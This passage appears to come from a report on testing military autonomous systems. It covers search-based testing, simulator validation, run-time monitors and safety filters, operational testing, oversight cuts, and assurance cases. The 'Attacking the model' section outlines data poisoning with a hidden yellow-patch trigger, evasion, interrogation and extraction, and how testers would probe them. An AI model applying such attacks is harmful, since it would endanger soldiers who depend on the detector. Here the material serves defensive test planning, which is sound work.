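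Chance makes the search harder because the same scenario can end differently each time it is run. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019), the simulated vehicle faced shifting currents and a drifting estimate of its own position. The researchers generated 40,000 scenarios by varying the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a forbidden area, and ran each one ten times. One scenario, run three times, ended once in complete success, once with the vehicle safe but the mission incomplete, and once with the mission complete but a safety rule broken. The vehicle's planner did not account for error in the position estimate, so even a small error could take the vehicle into the forbidden area.

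With results like these, the boundary is a wide band instead of a line. In further tests on artificial functions, the search did better than uniform sampling when the band was narrow, but its advantage shrank and finally disappeared as the band widened. For a vehicle with a noisy detector, testers should repeat scenarios before concluding that one passes and its neighbor fails.

Researchers and test facilities have since applied the method beyond these simple missions. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation on the tool, reports that naval test facilities have used it to find conditions that trigger safety faults in underwater vehicles. *Improving Evaluation Methodology for Autonomous Surface Vessel COLREGS Compliance* describes a study of a surface vessel that had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea while pursuing other goals.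 The researchers combined adaptive sampling with clustering and found that conventional tests did not fully show how the vessel's software behaved.

The surface vessel also shows why scoring matters, because a ship can avoid a collision and still turn so late that it frightens the other crew. Heistand and Payne, in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, score several aspects of an encounter separately and add up the marks, as a teacher would, so that testers can tell whether a new software version handles the vessel better than the last one. A similar scheme for the supply vehicle could deduct marks for braking hard or stopping with only a few centimeters to spare.

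### Falsification

Falsification is a related kind of search with a narrower aim, which is to break one precisely stated rule. Testers write the rule in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about what happens over time. The supply vehicle's rule might be:

always (person in path → gap greater than 2 meters)

The software calculates the margin by which a run obeyed or broke the rule, rather than recording only a pass or fail. Here the margin is the smallest gap while a person is in the path, minus two meters. If the vehicle stops 3.1 meters away, the margin is 1.1 meters. An optimizer then changes the scenario a little, perhaps by making the person step out later, and keeps changes that reduce the margin. A run with a gap of 2.4 meters still passes, but its margin of 0.4 meters shows that the search is getting closer to a failure. At a gap of 1.8 meters the margin is −0.2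 meters, and the testers have a counterexample.

The optimizer may find many versions of the same failure. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews methods that look for a varied set of failures instead, which is more useful to engineers deciding what to fix. If any of these searches finds no failures, the vehicle may be safe, or the search may have missed the scenarios in which it fails.

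### Why a search does not give a failure rate

A search goes looking for trouble, so the share of its runs that fail is not the share of real encounters that would fail. Suppose that in 0.5% of real encounters, someone steps out of long grass at dusk close to the minimum distance. The vehicle fails in 40% of those encounters and in 0.1% of all others. Its real failure rate is

0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.001 = 0.3%.

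A good search soon finds the long grass and spends, say, 800 of its 1,000 runs there. About 320 of those 800 runs fail, and few or none of the other 200 do. The failure rate in the search is about 32%, more than 100 times the real rate.

Testers can correct for this if they know how often each situation occurs in use. They would multiply the 40% by 0.5% and add the failure rate in ordinary conditions, weighted by how often those conditions occur. But 200 runs are too few to measure a rate of 0.1%. There is an 82% chance that none will fail, and the corrected estimate would then be 0.2%, which leaves out a third of the real failures. Testers may not know the 0.5% accurately either.

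A drop in failures from one search to the next is also an unreliable measure of progress, because after engineers fix the long-grass problem, the search will target a different weakness. To estimate a failure rate, testers need a separate sample of scenarios chosen at random in proportion to real use. They can add the worst cases from the search as extra trials, as long as they report the two sets separately.

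### Whether to believe the simulator

Simulators need verification and validation too. Validating a simulator means checking that its results match the real world closely enough for the intended use. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the simulator for that use. The department's rules on all three are in Instruction 5000.61.

The intended use matters because no simulator is accurate for every purpose. An official might accept the supply vehicle's simulator for testing stopping distances on dry gravel and short grass, but not for testing detection in the rain if nobody has compared its simulated raindrops with pictures from a wet lens.

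To validate the simulator, testers run the same scenarios in simulation and on the range, then compare the results. The Department of Defense wants them to compare the variability as well as the averages. Results with similar averages can have very different failure rates. Suppose the vehicle leaves an average gap of 6.0 meters in simulation and 6.1 meters on the range, but the standard deviation, which measures how much the gap varies, is 0.5 meters in simulation and 1.8 meters on the range. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the simulated vehicle will practically never stop less than two meters from a person, while the real one will do so in about 1.1% of encounters and miss its requirement.

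Testers can also analyze all the runs together, marking each as simulated or live. If simulated and live results differ only slightly on gravel but widely in long grass, the engineers know to improve the simulator's model of long grass. They should hold back some range trials for a final comparison, since a simulator adjusted to match certain trials will agree with those trials.

The department prefers government-owned simulators because a contractor has an interest in a good result. It also wants the simulator to run the vehicle's actual software where practical, which can require contract terms that give testers a copy. Using the actual software can also slow testing, because some driving software works properly only in real time. Each computer may then complete four runs an hour, rather than the thousands promised. Simulators built on Unity and Unreal, two popular simulation engines, are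 also harder to connect because the engines handle rotation differently.

### How much credit simulated trials can earn

The department regards simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. A program still has to decide how much a simulated trial counts toward the 299 clean trials that the vehicle's 1% requirement calls for.

Gaps in a simulator limit how low a failure rate its results can support. Suppose a simulator is accurate except that it omits mud on the camera, which affects 0.5% of real encounters. A million simulated runs without a failure would support a failure limit of about three in a million inside the simulator. But the vehicle might fail every time its lens is muddy, so its real failure rate could still be about 0.5%, and ten million runs would barely change that figure. The simulator could save a great deal of range time if the requirement were a failure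 rate below 1%, but it would be of little use for a requirement of one in a million until someone dealt with the mud problem.

Testers rarely know in advance what share of real failures a simulator will miss, but they can roughly estimate it by replaying range failures in the simulator. If it reproduces eight out of ten, it may be missing a fifth of all failures. Ten is a small sample, though, and the true share it reproduces could plausibly be as low as 49%. A cautious program would therefore assume that the real failure rate might be twice the simulated one and keep enough live trials to test the conditions the simulator handles worst.

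### Run-time monitors

Trials alone cannot show that dangerous mistakes are rare enough, so the vehicle may also need a run-time monitor that switches control to a trusted backup when the vehicle is about to break a safety limit. The monitor does not rely on the internal workings of the detector and planner, so it can be used however complex they are.

On the supply vehicle, the monitor could use the radar, and the backup controller would do nothing except brake. The monitor has to act while there is still room to stop, so it switches when the distance to the nearest object ahead falls to

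*vt* + *v*² / 2*a* + *m*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the time the brakes take to respond, *a* the deceleration and *m* the gap to leave. At five meters a second, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of three meters per second squared and a gap of two meters, the limit is about 7.7 meters. On wet ground, where the vehicle might manage a deceleration of only two, it is 9.75 meters. A monitor that assumes dry ground will switch too late in the rain. One that always assumes wet ground will sometimes brake when the planner was about to stop safely anyway.

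The Department of Defense says that setting such limits is one of the harder parts of the job, particularly when safety depends on many quantities at once. The monitor also uses computing power and needs its own tests.

Testing the learned part and the monitor separately can reduce the number of trials needed. The vehicle hits someone only if both parts fail. If each fails independently in fewer than 1% of the cases it faces, both fail in fewer than 0.01% of encounters. Testing the whole vehicle against a 0.01% limit would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testing each part against a 1% limit takes 299, or 598 in total, although the combined result has a confidence of only about 90%. Engineers can also read the monitor's few lines of code and perhaps prove that it always brakes in time if its distance and speed readings are correct.

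The calculation is valid only if testers try the monitor in situations where the learned part fails. If they choose easy situations, such as a dummy standing on gravel, they may not discover that long grass hides a person from both the radar and the camera. The failures found in the earlier search are a good place to start.

The Department of Defense's guidebook allows weaker evidence for the autonomy itself when a system carries a validated monitor. The program then concentrates on showing that the system stays within agreed risks. But a single safeguard does not reduce the minimum software analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires for a hazard that could kill someone. A program that hopes to save work by adding a monitor should get its safety authority's written agreement before cutting anything from the test plan.

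Monitors also protect people during the tests. ExecutiveGov's *Johns Hopkins APL Develops Safety Verification Tool for Autonomous Vehicles* describes TACE, a monitor built by the Johns Hopkins laboratory. It sits between the autonomy software and the vehicle's safety-critical controls and watches the commands passing between them. Lutz discusses its use with low-cost test vehicles and the effort to bring it to the range at Edwards Air Force Base in California. With a reliable monitor, testers can try riskier maneuvers and unfinished software without expecting to lose the vehicle.

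### Learned controllers and safety filters on the X-62A

A truck can usually stop when something goes wrong, but a fighter jet cannot. The best-known aircraft for testing learned controllers in flight is the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified for research.

The work grew out of Air Combat Evolution, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that used dogfighting to study how far pilots can trust autonomy. DARPA first invited eight companies to enter software pilots in a knockout tournament. Developers later loaded one such agent onto the X-62A. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that it controlled the jet on several flights against various simulated opponents. Because the opponents were simulated, a bad decision could lose the fight without causing a collision.

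*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training controllers for Air Combat Evolution took up to several years. Another team trained a different kind of neural network and had it flying the aircraft within six months. Before the first flight, the teams had to keep to a fixed task, training method, and set of inputs and commands. These constraints make versions easier to compare, but they also make the flights weak evidence about a controller with different sensors or a different task.

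Researchers meanwhile worked on a safety filter for the same aircraft, a monitor that adjusts commands instead of switching to a backup. It uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary based on how close it already is. For example, if the aircraft may lose no more than a fifth of its remaining height above a minimum altitude each second, it could descend at up to 200 meters a second when it is 1,000 meters above the minimum, but only 20 meters a second when it is 100 meters above. The filter changes only unsafe commands, and changes them as little as it can.

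Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tried a similar approach on small drones that stood in for spacecraft (*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, 2024). Neural networks steered the drones while safety software enforced limits on position and speed. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations of the X-62A that used a model based on flight data. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated jet toward another aircraft, and a safety filter changed its commands to avoid a collision.

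Flight tests of a filter called Guardrails followed between September 9 and 20, 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the researchers worked with the Test Pilot School at Edwards and tried different combinations of safety limits. A human pilot flew the X-62A, although an AI pilot can also fly it. In some tests, the pilot tried to push the jet past its limits. The filter passed all 14 test points.

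Fourteen passes are good evidence that the filter works in the conditions the team chose, several of them demanding, but they do not measure its reliability. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of real flying, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 19%. A human pilot may also test the limits differently from a neural network, which can send abrupt or strange commands that no pilot would think of. The simulations with a learned controller help fill that gap, but they depend on the accuracy of the aircraft model.

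These flights have not tested all the conditions that uncrewed combat aircraft will face. As of 2025, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, the X-62A did not use real-world sensors, face uncooperative opponents or fly anything other than air-to-air missions. The Air Force planned to continue with operationally equipped F-16s in the VENOM program. An uncrewed aircraft will have to find its opponent with its own sensors. If it goes wrong, nobody on board can take over, and a pilot on the ground may not be able to if an enemy jams the radio link. Its safety will depend heavily on the onboard monitor, so testers need to try that monitor with faulty sensor readings and a learned controller at the same time.

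## Operational testing and the independence of testers

Range trials can show that the supply vehicle stops for a dummy when people who know it well are running the trial. In an infantry unit, tired soldiers would overload it, send it out in the dark and cross its path without looking, while an enemy tried to jam its radio or block its route. Operational testing includes typical users and realistic threats, and an organization separate from the developer judges the results.

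An independent tester matters most when a run goes wrong and someone must decide whether the failure counts. Suppose the vehicle hits a dummy after a soldier skipped a start-up check. The contractor would probably call that user error and ask to strike the run from the results. An operational tester would ask how many soldiers skip the check after normal training, and if half of them do, the failure should count.

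### Effective, suitable and survivable

The operational test office (DOT&E) judges several qualities of a system separately. A system is operationally effective if a unit equipped with it can accomplish its mission. It is suitable if the unit can keep it running and use it safely, which depends on reliability, maintenance and training. It is survivable if it withstands enemy action, including jamming and cyberattack. For weapons, the office also judges lethality. The supply vehicle could be effective because it gets water to the platoon on time, yet unsuitable because it needs a contractor's engineer every morning.

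DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the share of systems of all kinds that earned a clean verdict:

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The 2025 figures cover too few systems to show a trend. If the long-run rate of 53% still held, four or fewer of 11 systems would be effective about one time in five. The nine-year figures are more informative, and they show that close to half of the systems were at best partly effective and more than half were at best partly suitable.

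The office also judges the tests themselves. Of 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025, it rated the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the lower ratings included fielding systems early without operational testing and testing systems that differed from those troops would receive.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot air defense system tracks objects by radar, classifies them in software and can fire with very little human input. In 2003 its software followed hand-written rules, but its failures that year still influence how testers think about operators and automation.

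On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

After a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, a British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software's criteria for identifying radar-homing missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, with little outside information. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The crew decided to fire, so a rule that only required a human decision would not have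 saved the Tornado.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Patriot batteries engaged only nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile would have produced about 41 false targets alongside the nine real ones. A test full of incoming missiles could not have shown how crews would cope if false targets outnumbered real ones.

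John Hawley, an army psychologist who spent years studying the system, later wrote that operational tests had already exposed the misclassification problem. Neither the software upgrades nor the crews' training dealt with it adequately. In his account, the people who received the testers' findings did not act on them.

### Predicting, noticing and intervening

For AI-enabled systems, Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its operating envelope. Testers also evaluate whether users recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm. Other measures include how often the system takes actions nobody requested, how quickly it responds to a user, and whether the instructions are adequate.

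The manual also tells testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". That wording is weak, because the Patriot crews had plenty of confidence. It is more useful to measure whether users' trust matches the system's real performance, as in CDAO's human-interaction framework.

DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only means of evaluating workload, fatigue and frustration. They are less useful for evaluating how well soldiers predict what a vehicle will do and intervene, because testers can observe both directly. For example, checking whether a soldier can correctly predict the vehicle's next ten moves gives better evidence than a survey in which the soldier ticks "I always know what the vehicle will do".

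### Attacking the model

Live fire testing once meant mainly bullets, blast and fragments. For AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense now requires it to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Applied to the supply vehicle, the four named attacks might look like this:

- In data poisoning, an enemy tampers with the data that the model learns from. Someone might slip a few hundred pictures into the training set in which people wearing a certain yellow patch carry the label "background".
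- In evasion, an enemy alters what the camera sees, with patterned clothing or decoy boards.
- In interrogation, an enemy queries the system to learn how it behaves. With a captured vehicle, this could mean walking dummies past the camera until its blind spots are clear.
- In extraction, an enemy gets information out of the system, such as a working copy of the detector or traces of the images used to train it.

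Poisoning is the hardest of these to test on a finished vehicle. A detector that ignores people with yellow patches may score normally on an independent test set because nobody in those images wears one. Testers can instead add mislabeled images to a copy of the training data, have engineers retrain the detector on it, and see whether the data review or later tests detect the change. They need the contractor's training data and computing environment for this.

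Evasion tests should use the complete vehicle, because a pattern that makes the detector miss an obstacle every time does little harm if the radar still triggers the brakes. Backup systems don't help against decoy boards, since none will make the vehicle drive on.

The manual's live fire rules for AI do not state how many attacks testers must try, how much the attacker should know, or what result is acceptable. A test plan should therefore specify the attacker's access, because a detector that withstands printed attacks from someone with no inside knowledge may fail against someone who has its parameters.

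### A trial for the supply vehicle

Suppose the army borrows an infantry company that had no part in the vehicle's development. The soldiers take the standard course, then spend two weeks in a training area where the contractor has never taken photographs. They order 60 resupply runs, half of them at night, and make another 20 with ordinary trucks for comparison. The contractor's staff stay away unless they would also accompany the vehicles in war, and nobody changes the software.

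| Question | What the testers arrange | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Does the unit get its supplies? | Soldiers order water and ammunition as they would in the field | Loads that arrive on time, compared with the trucks |
| Can the unit keep the vehicles running? | Soldiers do their own maintenance from the manuals | Breakdowns, repair hours, needless stops |
| Does the vehicle survive an enemy? | An opposing force jams radios, makes smoke and puts up decoy boards | Runs lost, time to recover |
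| Can soldiers predict it? | They watch recordings that pause just before the vehicle reacts | Correct calls, counted separately for stops and failures |
| Do they notice misbehavior? | Testers secretly make the planner ignore the detector on a few runs | Time until a soldier reacts |
| Can they intervene in time? | The same runs, some with a jammed radio link | Gap between the vehicle and the dummy |

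The testers have to score the prediction test carefully. Suppose the soldiers see 100 recordings, and the vehicle stops properly in 80 and fails to in 20. Someone who always answers "it will stop" scores 80%. A soldier who scores 84% may seem well trained, but if that soldier predicted all 80 stops correctly, they predicted only four of the 20 failures.

Testers can calculate in advance how long a soldier has to step in during the intervention test. On dry ground at five meters a second, the vehicle must start braking about 7.7 meters from a person to stop two meters short. If the person is 20 meters ahead when the vehicle should start reacting, the soldier has about 2.5 seconds to notice that it isn't slowing, decide that something is wrong and press the stop button. Half a second of radio delay reduces that to about two seconds. At two meters a second, the soldier would have more than eight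 seconds. If the trial shows that soldiers typically take four seconds, human supervision is not a real safeguard at full speed.

After the first fault, a soldier will watch the vehicle much more closely than anyone would after three uneventful weeks, so only the first fault each soldier meets gives a fair result. To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that soldiers intervene in time in at least 90% of unexpected faults, the testers would need 29 different soldiers to succeed without a failure. They would also have to keep those soldiers from warning one another about the faults.

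Because nobody should stand in front of a vehicle that has been deliberately made faulty, testers use moving dummies in these runs and leave the run-time monitor on as a last resort. A run counts as a human success only if the soldier pressed stop before the monitor acted.

Sixty runs are far too few to measure how often the vehicle fails to stop for people, so that figure has to come from the earlier range trials. The company's two weeks of testing can reveal problems that range trials would miss, such as soldiers hanging wet ponchos over the camera.

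### A published test of an autonomous system

Few operational tests of autonomous systems with learned components are public in any detail. One is the US Navy's 2019 test of Knifefish, an undersea vehicle that searches for mines on its own. After the crew recovers the vehicle, machine-learning software at a separate station processes the sensor data to help find the mines. The software does not steer the vehicle.

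DOT&E's *Knifefish UUV* describes an operational assessment near the entrance to Boston harbor in May 2019. Trained Navy operators ran 12 missions in two areas seeded with dummy mines. DOT&E concluded that Knifefish needed further development before it would be effective and suitable. The system was available for use more often than required but did not meet the Navy's reliability threshold. Hardware failures ended two sorties early, and hardware and software faults delayed the analysis afterwards. Nobody tested cybersecurity, because the software was still changing.

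The Knifefish test took place in waters similar to those where the developers had trained and tuned the classification software, with dummy mines of types they had also used. The office therefore could not assess how well Knifefish would perform in new environments. It also lacked data on whether the system could find other kinds of mine or tell a mine from harmless objects of similar shape.

The same problem arises when test images resemble training images too closely, but this test required ships, crews and months of planning. To avoid it, a program should check the training data when choosing a test site. The Knifefish entry also shows why an independent evaluator is useful. A program office could have reported the 12 missions accurately without pointing out what they did not test.

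Other results are secret. DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)* concerns a Marine Corps boat that could maneuver autonomously and launch loitering munitions, small drones that search for a target and crash into it. The office issued a classified report of its early assessment in May 2024, and the Marine Corps has since terminated the program.

### The case for faster testing

Almost everyone in the American debate wants testing to move faster. They disagree about whether independent testers are part of the delay.

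There is a strong argument for testing autonomous systems quickly. Troops who wait years for a working supply vehicle keep driving trucks through ambushes. An enemy can change its jammers in weeks, so a slow test campaign may test the vehicle against threats that are already out of date. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that test safety rules should reflect the different risk to human life when nobody is on board. That would help more with an uncrewed aircraft over an empty range than with a vehicle that is supposed to drive among soldiers.

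After Congress asked for ways to speed up testing, the Defense Science Board's *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) called for a strategic shift in how the Defense Department tests, made possible by better use of digital engineering, modern test infrastructure, a trained workforce and refined oversight. Most of these require money and people before they save time. For the F-35 fighter, for example, a new simulator let testers run scenarios with dense enemy defenses that they could not stage in the open air, which made an adequate operational test possible, according to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*.

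In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an acquisition strategy that reorganized program management. Under the strategy, the department is also to modernize test infrastructure, reduce test oversight, adopt an adaptable approach to testing and streamline requirements, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The operational test office, DOT&E, has endorsed much of this. It wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from all three.

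It is less clear whether oversight causes much of the delay. The average expected time to deliver a first capability rose from ten years for the major programs GAO examined in 2019 to about 12 for those it examined in 2025. Programs often attribute delays to problems discovered in testing, but GAO compares testing to the "canary in the coal mine" and traces much of the trouble to optimistic plans made years earlier. A test that exposes a faulty brake controller delays the vehicle, but an accident caused by that fault would delay it too.

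The test office's own record suggests that it rarely blocks a program outright. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 test plans and 28 test strategies, and rejected one of each. The two rejected documents did not provide enough resources to check the simulations properly. These counts don't include the time programs spend waiting and revising drafts, which could still be considerable.

GAO recommends a different way to gain speed. It compared the department's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital models and collect user feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but those for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five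 and rejected one. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) similarly found that better tools and more engagement with the fleet could make the Navy's operational tests timelier and more useful.

Involving testers early can make them less independent. A tester who helped write the supply vehicle's requirements may find it awkward to report, three years later, that those requirements were wrong. A program can limit this problem by sharing data freely but keeping some judgments separate, so that operational testers watch every range trial but hold their own test images and write their own verdict.

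### Cuts to the test office

Congress created the operational test office in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifles that jammed in Vietnam. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the changes to save $300 million a year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials said the cuts might speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing critical independent oversight.

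The testing office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. Its oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173, according to audit figures in an August letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office (2026). Some programs left the list because the department had canceled or merged them, and others because the testing office decided they no longer needed oversight. The load still rose from 2.5 programs per filled civilian position to almost six per remaining position. These ratios exclude military staff and analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose support Hegseth's order also ended.

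GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The staff who assess individual programs told auditors that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They also warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

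That warning comes from people with an interest in the size of their office, and it describes a risk, not a known case of a faulty weapon. But undocumented shortfalls are hard to find in the records, so the absence of known cases a year after the cuts is not very reassuring. There is also little public evidence for the claimed savings. As of May 2026, the department had given no analysis to justify the reorganization, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

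The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The fiscal 2027 proposal would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, so Congress has grounds to ask how the office could still carry out those duties.

The supply vehicle would be affected mainly if the army bought it through the middle tier. In fiscal 2024 the test office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of such programs. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this pathway to avoid some operational and live fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of these programs. GAO also asked whether the department needs its own repository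 of test data, so that testers don't lose access to data again when a contract is canceled.

Other parts of the Pentagon are also short of AI expertise. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reports on an October audit of CDAO. The office's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. Manual 5000.101 requires every test team to include experts in AI or autonomy, and small programs may struggle to find them.

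### The end of easy public access

On July 30, 2026, the operational test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, the department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". POGO has put copies of the reports online, and the original files were still on the department's site on August 17.

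Removing links to the old reports protects little, because the reports were unclassified when the office wrote them and copies are now widely available. The security argument for the removal is reasonable, since an enemy that reads 25 years of reports side by side may learn more than any single report reveals. But federal law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no controls on its distribution. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes lawmakers' demands for an explanation. It is unclear whether the office will publish its next report.

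Other programs can also learn from these entries. A team building an autonomous mine hunter, for example, could learn from the Knifefish entry to test in unfamiliar waters. If future entries are harder to find, programs are more likely to repeat earlier mistakes.

### Who would run the tests

The alternative test pathway in the compromise defense bill for fiscal 2027 would presumably let some programs follow different rules from the standard ones. Its effect on independence will depend mainly on who approves the test plan and who reports the results. A pathway that let testers combine trials and reuse contractor data, while the director still approved the plan, would fit GAO's advice well. Giving approval to the official responsible for buying the system would save time by removing the independent check. It is unconfirmed which of these versions the section resembles. The bill also has a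 section on deputy directors, the level at which the 2025 reorganization eliminated the senior civilian posts. Those posts had given the office more equal standing with the military leaders of weapon programs.

A Senate proposal would go further for one class of equipment by making a new robotics command the main operational tester of the systems it would use. The idea has merit. The command would have experienced operators and a strong reason to find faults, because its own troops would depend on the machines. It could also test a retrained detector within days, on the terrain where its units were about to work.

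But a command built around robots would have a stake in their success, because its budget, size and commanders' careers would depend on fielding them. Its operators would also soon become specialists, so their results would be a poor guide to how an ordinary infantry platoon would handle a supply vehicle after a short course. The services' existing test organizations face some of the same pressure, since each belongs to a service that wants the equipment. The outside check has been a director who approves test plans for programs under oversight and reports to Congress.

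The command could run the trials while the director kept those two powers for any system that can kill or seriously injure people. This would preserve most of the speed, but the office would need more than 30 civilian positions unless it dropped other programs.

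## The assurance case, the fielding decision and retesting after changes

By the end of operational testing, the supply vehicle's program office has image scores, simulation logs, range results and an infantry company's notes from two weeks in the field. An official then has to decide whether to field the vehicle. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, warns that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". An assurance case supplies the argument by explaining, step by step, why the evidence justifies using a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. British contractors already have to write one that covers risk to life. The US Department of Defense recommends the method in its advisory guidebook on autonomous systems.

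### The parts of a case

An assurance case starts with a claim, a statement that could be false, such as "the vehicle stops for people at dusk". The evidence might be 60 clean trials at dusk. The argument is the reason those trials support the claim, for instance that testers varied the terrain and the dummy's posture at random. The assumptions are the things accepted without proof, for instance that the dummy looks enough like a person to the camera. Authors break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. Many draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a separate shape for each kind of element.

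A test report usually leaves readers to work out how the results show that a system is safe. An assurance case writes that argument out, which makes gaps easier to see, especially for autonomous systems. Tate observes that military testing has mostly established what a system can do, whereas safety depends on confirming what it won't do. He also wants evidence that a system behaves well for the right reasons, because those reasons are what carry over to untested situations.

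The Department of Defense acknowledges that assurance cases take time and money, become hard to manage, and offer no easy way to calculate overall confidence. If a claim depends on four narrower claims, each 95% certain, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard concerns the quality of the safety argument and is not a test. A company chooses its own technology and tests, and must then argue that the product is safe. Philip Koopman, the engineer who drove the standard's development, described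 it to Underwriters Laboratories as requirements and safety lessons that inform a safety case.

The scope text on GlobalSpec describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and says design teams are expected to add to the standard's lists of topics. The supply vehicle's team would have to do so, because lists that grew out of work on road vehicles might not cover the risk to soldiers asleep in a field.

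### AMLAS, for the learned component

The University of York's AMLAS method covers a learned component from its first safety requirement to its installation. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, and the team writes part of the argument at the end of each. For the detector, the stages would go roughly like this:

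1. Scoping. Safety engineers decide how much of the vehicle's safety depends on the detector. They can ask less of it if a radar brake covers some of the same dangers. If they count on a soldier with a stop button, they have to allow for the soldier trusting the machine too much.
2. Requirements. Engineers translate "find people in time" into something they can measure on images. One example in the guidance is to identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and another is to do so whatever the person's pose. Experts or simulations then check whether a detector that met the numbers would really make the vehicle safe.
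3. Data. The team specifies which images it needs and collects separate sets for development, internal tests and verification. The labels matter as well. In one medical example, a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled their disagreements over labels instead of taking a majority vote. People labeling dark shapes in grass will disagree too.
4. Learning. Developers train several models and record why they chose one. Two detectors may have the same overall score, though one is better with people lying down and the other with people far away.
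5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers check every safety requirement in at least one way, using images that the developers have not seen. They also record how they kept those images secret.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the detector, test it in realistic scenarios, and predict its errors so that the rest of the vehicle can tolerate them. A person does not vanish in the real world, so the planner can ignore a gap of a few frames. The team repeats this stage for every later update.

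*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for the pedestrian detection component of an emergency braking system. It reports that the process produces 34 evidence documents. A program manager could use the list of these documents to decide what to ask for in a contract. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) works through a case for a driving system's object detector and reports that AMLAS has supported defense policy and guidance.

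In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues take the acceptable risk as an input, so the army has to set the supply vehicle's 1% limit. They also concentrate on models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. The US operational test manual excludes planners that learn this way, so a program that has one could start with the adapted method.

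### SACE, for the whole machine

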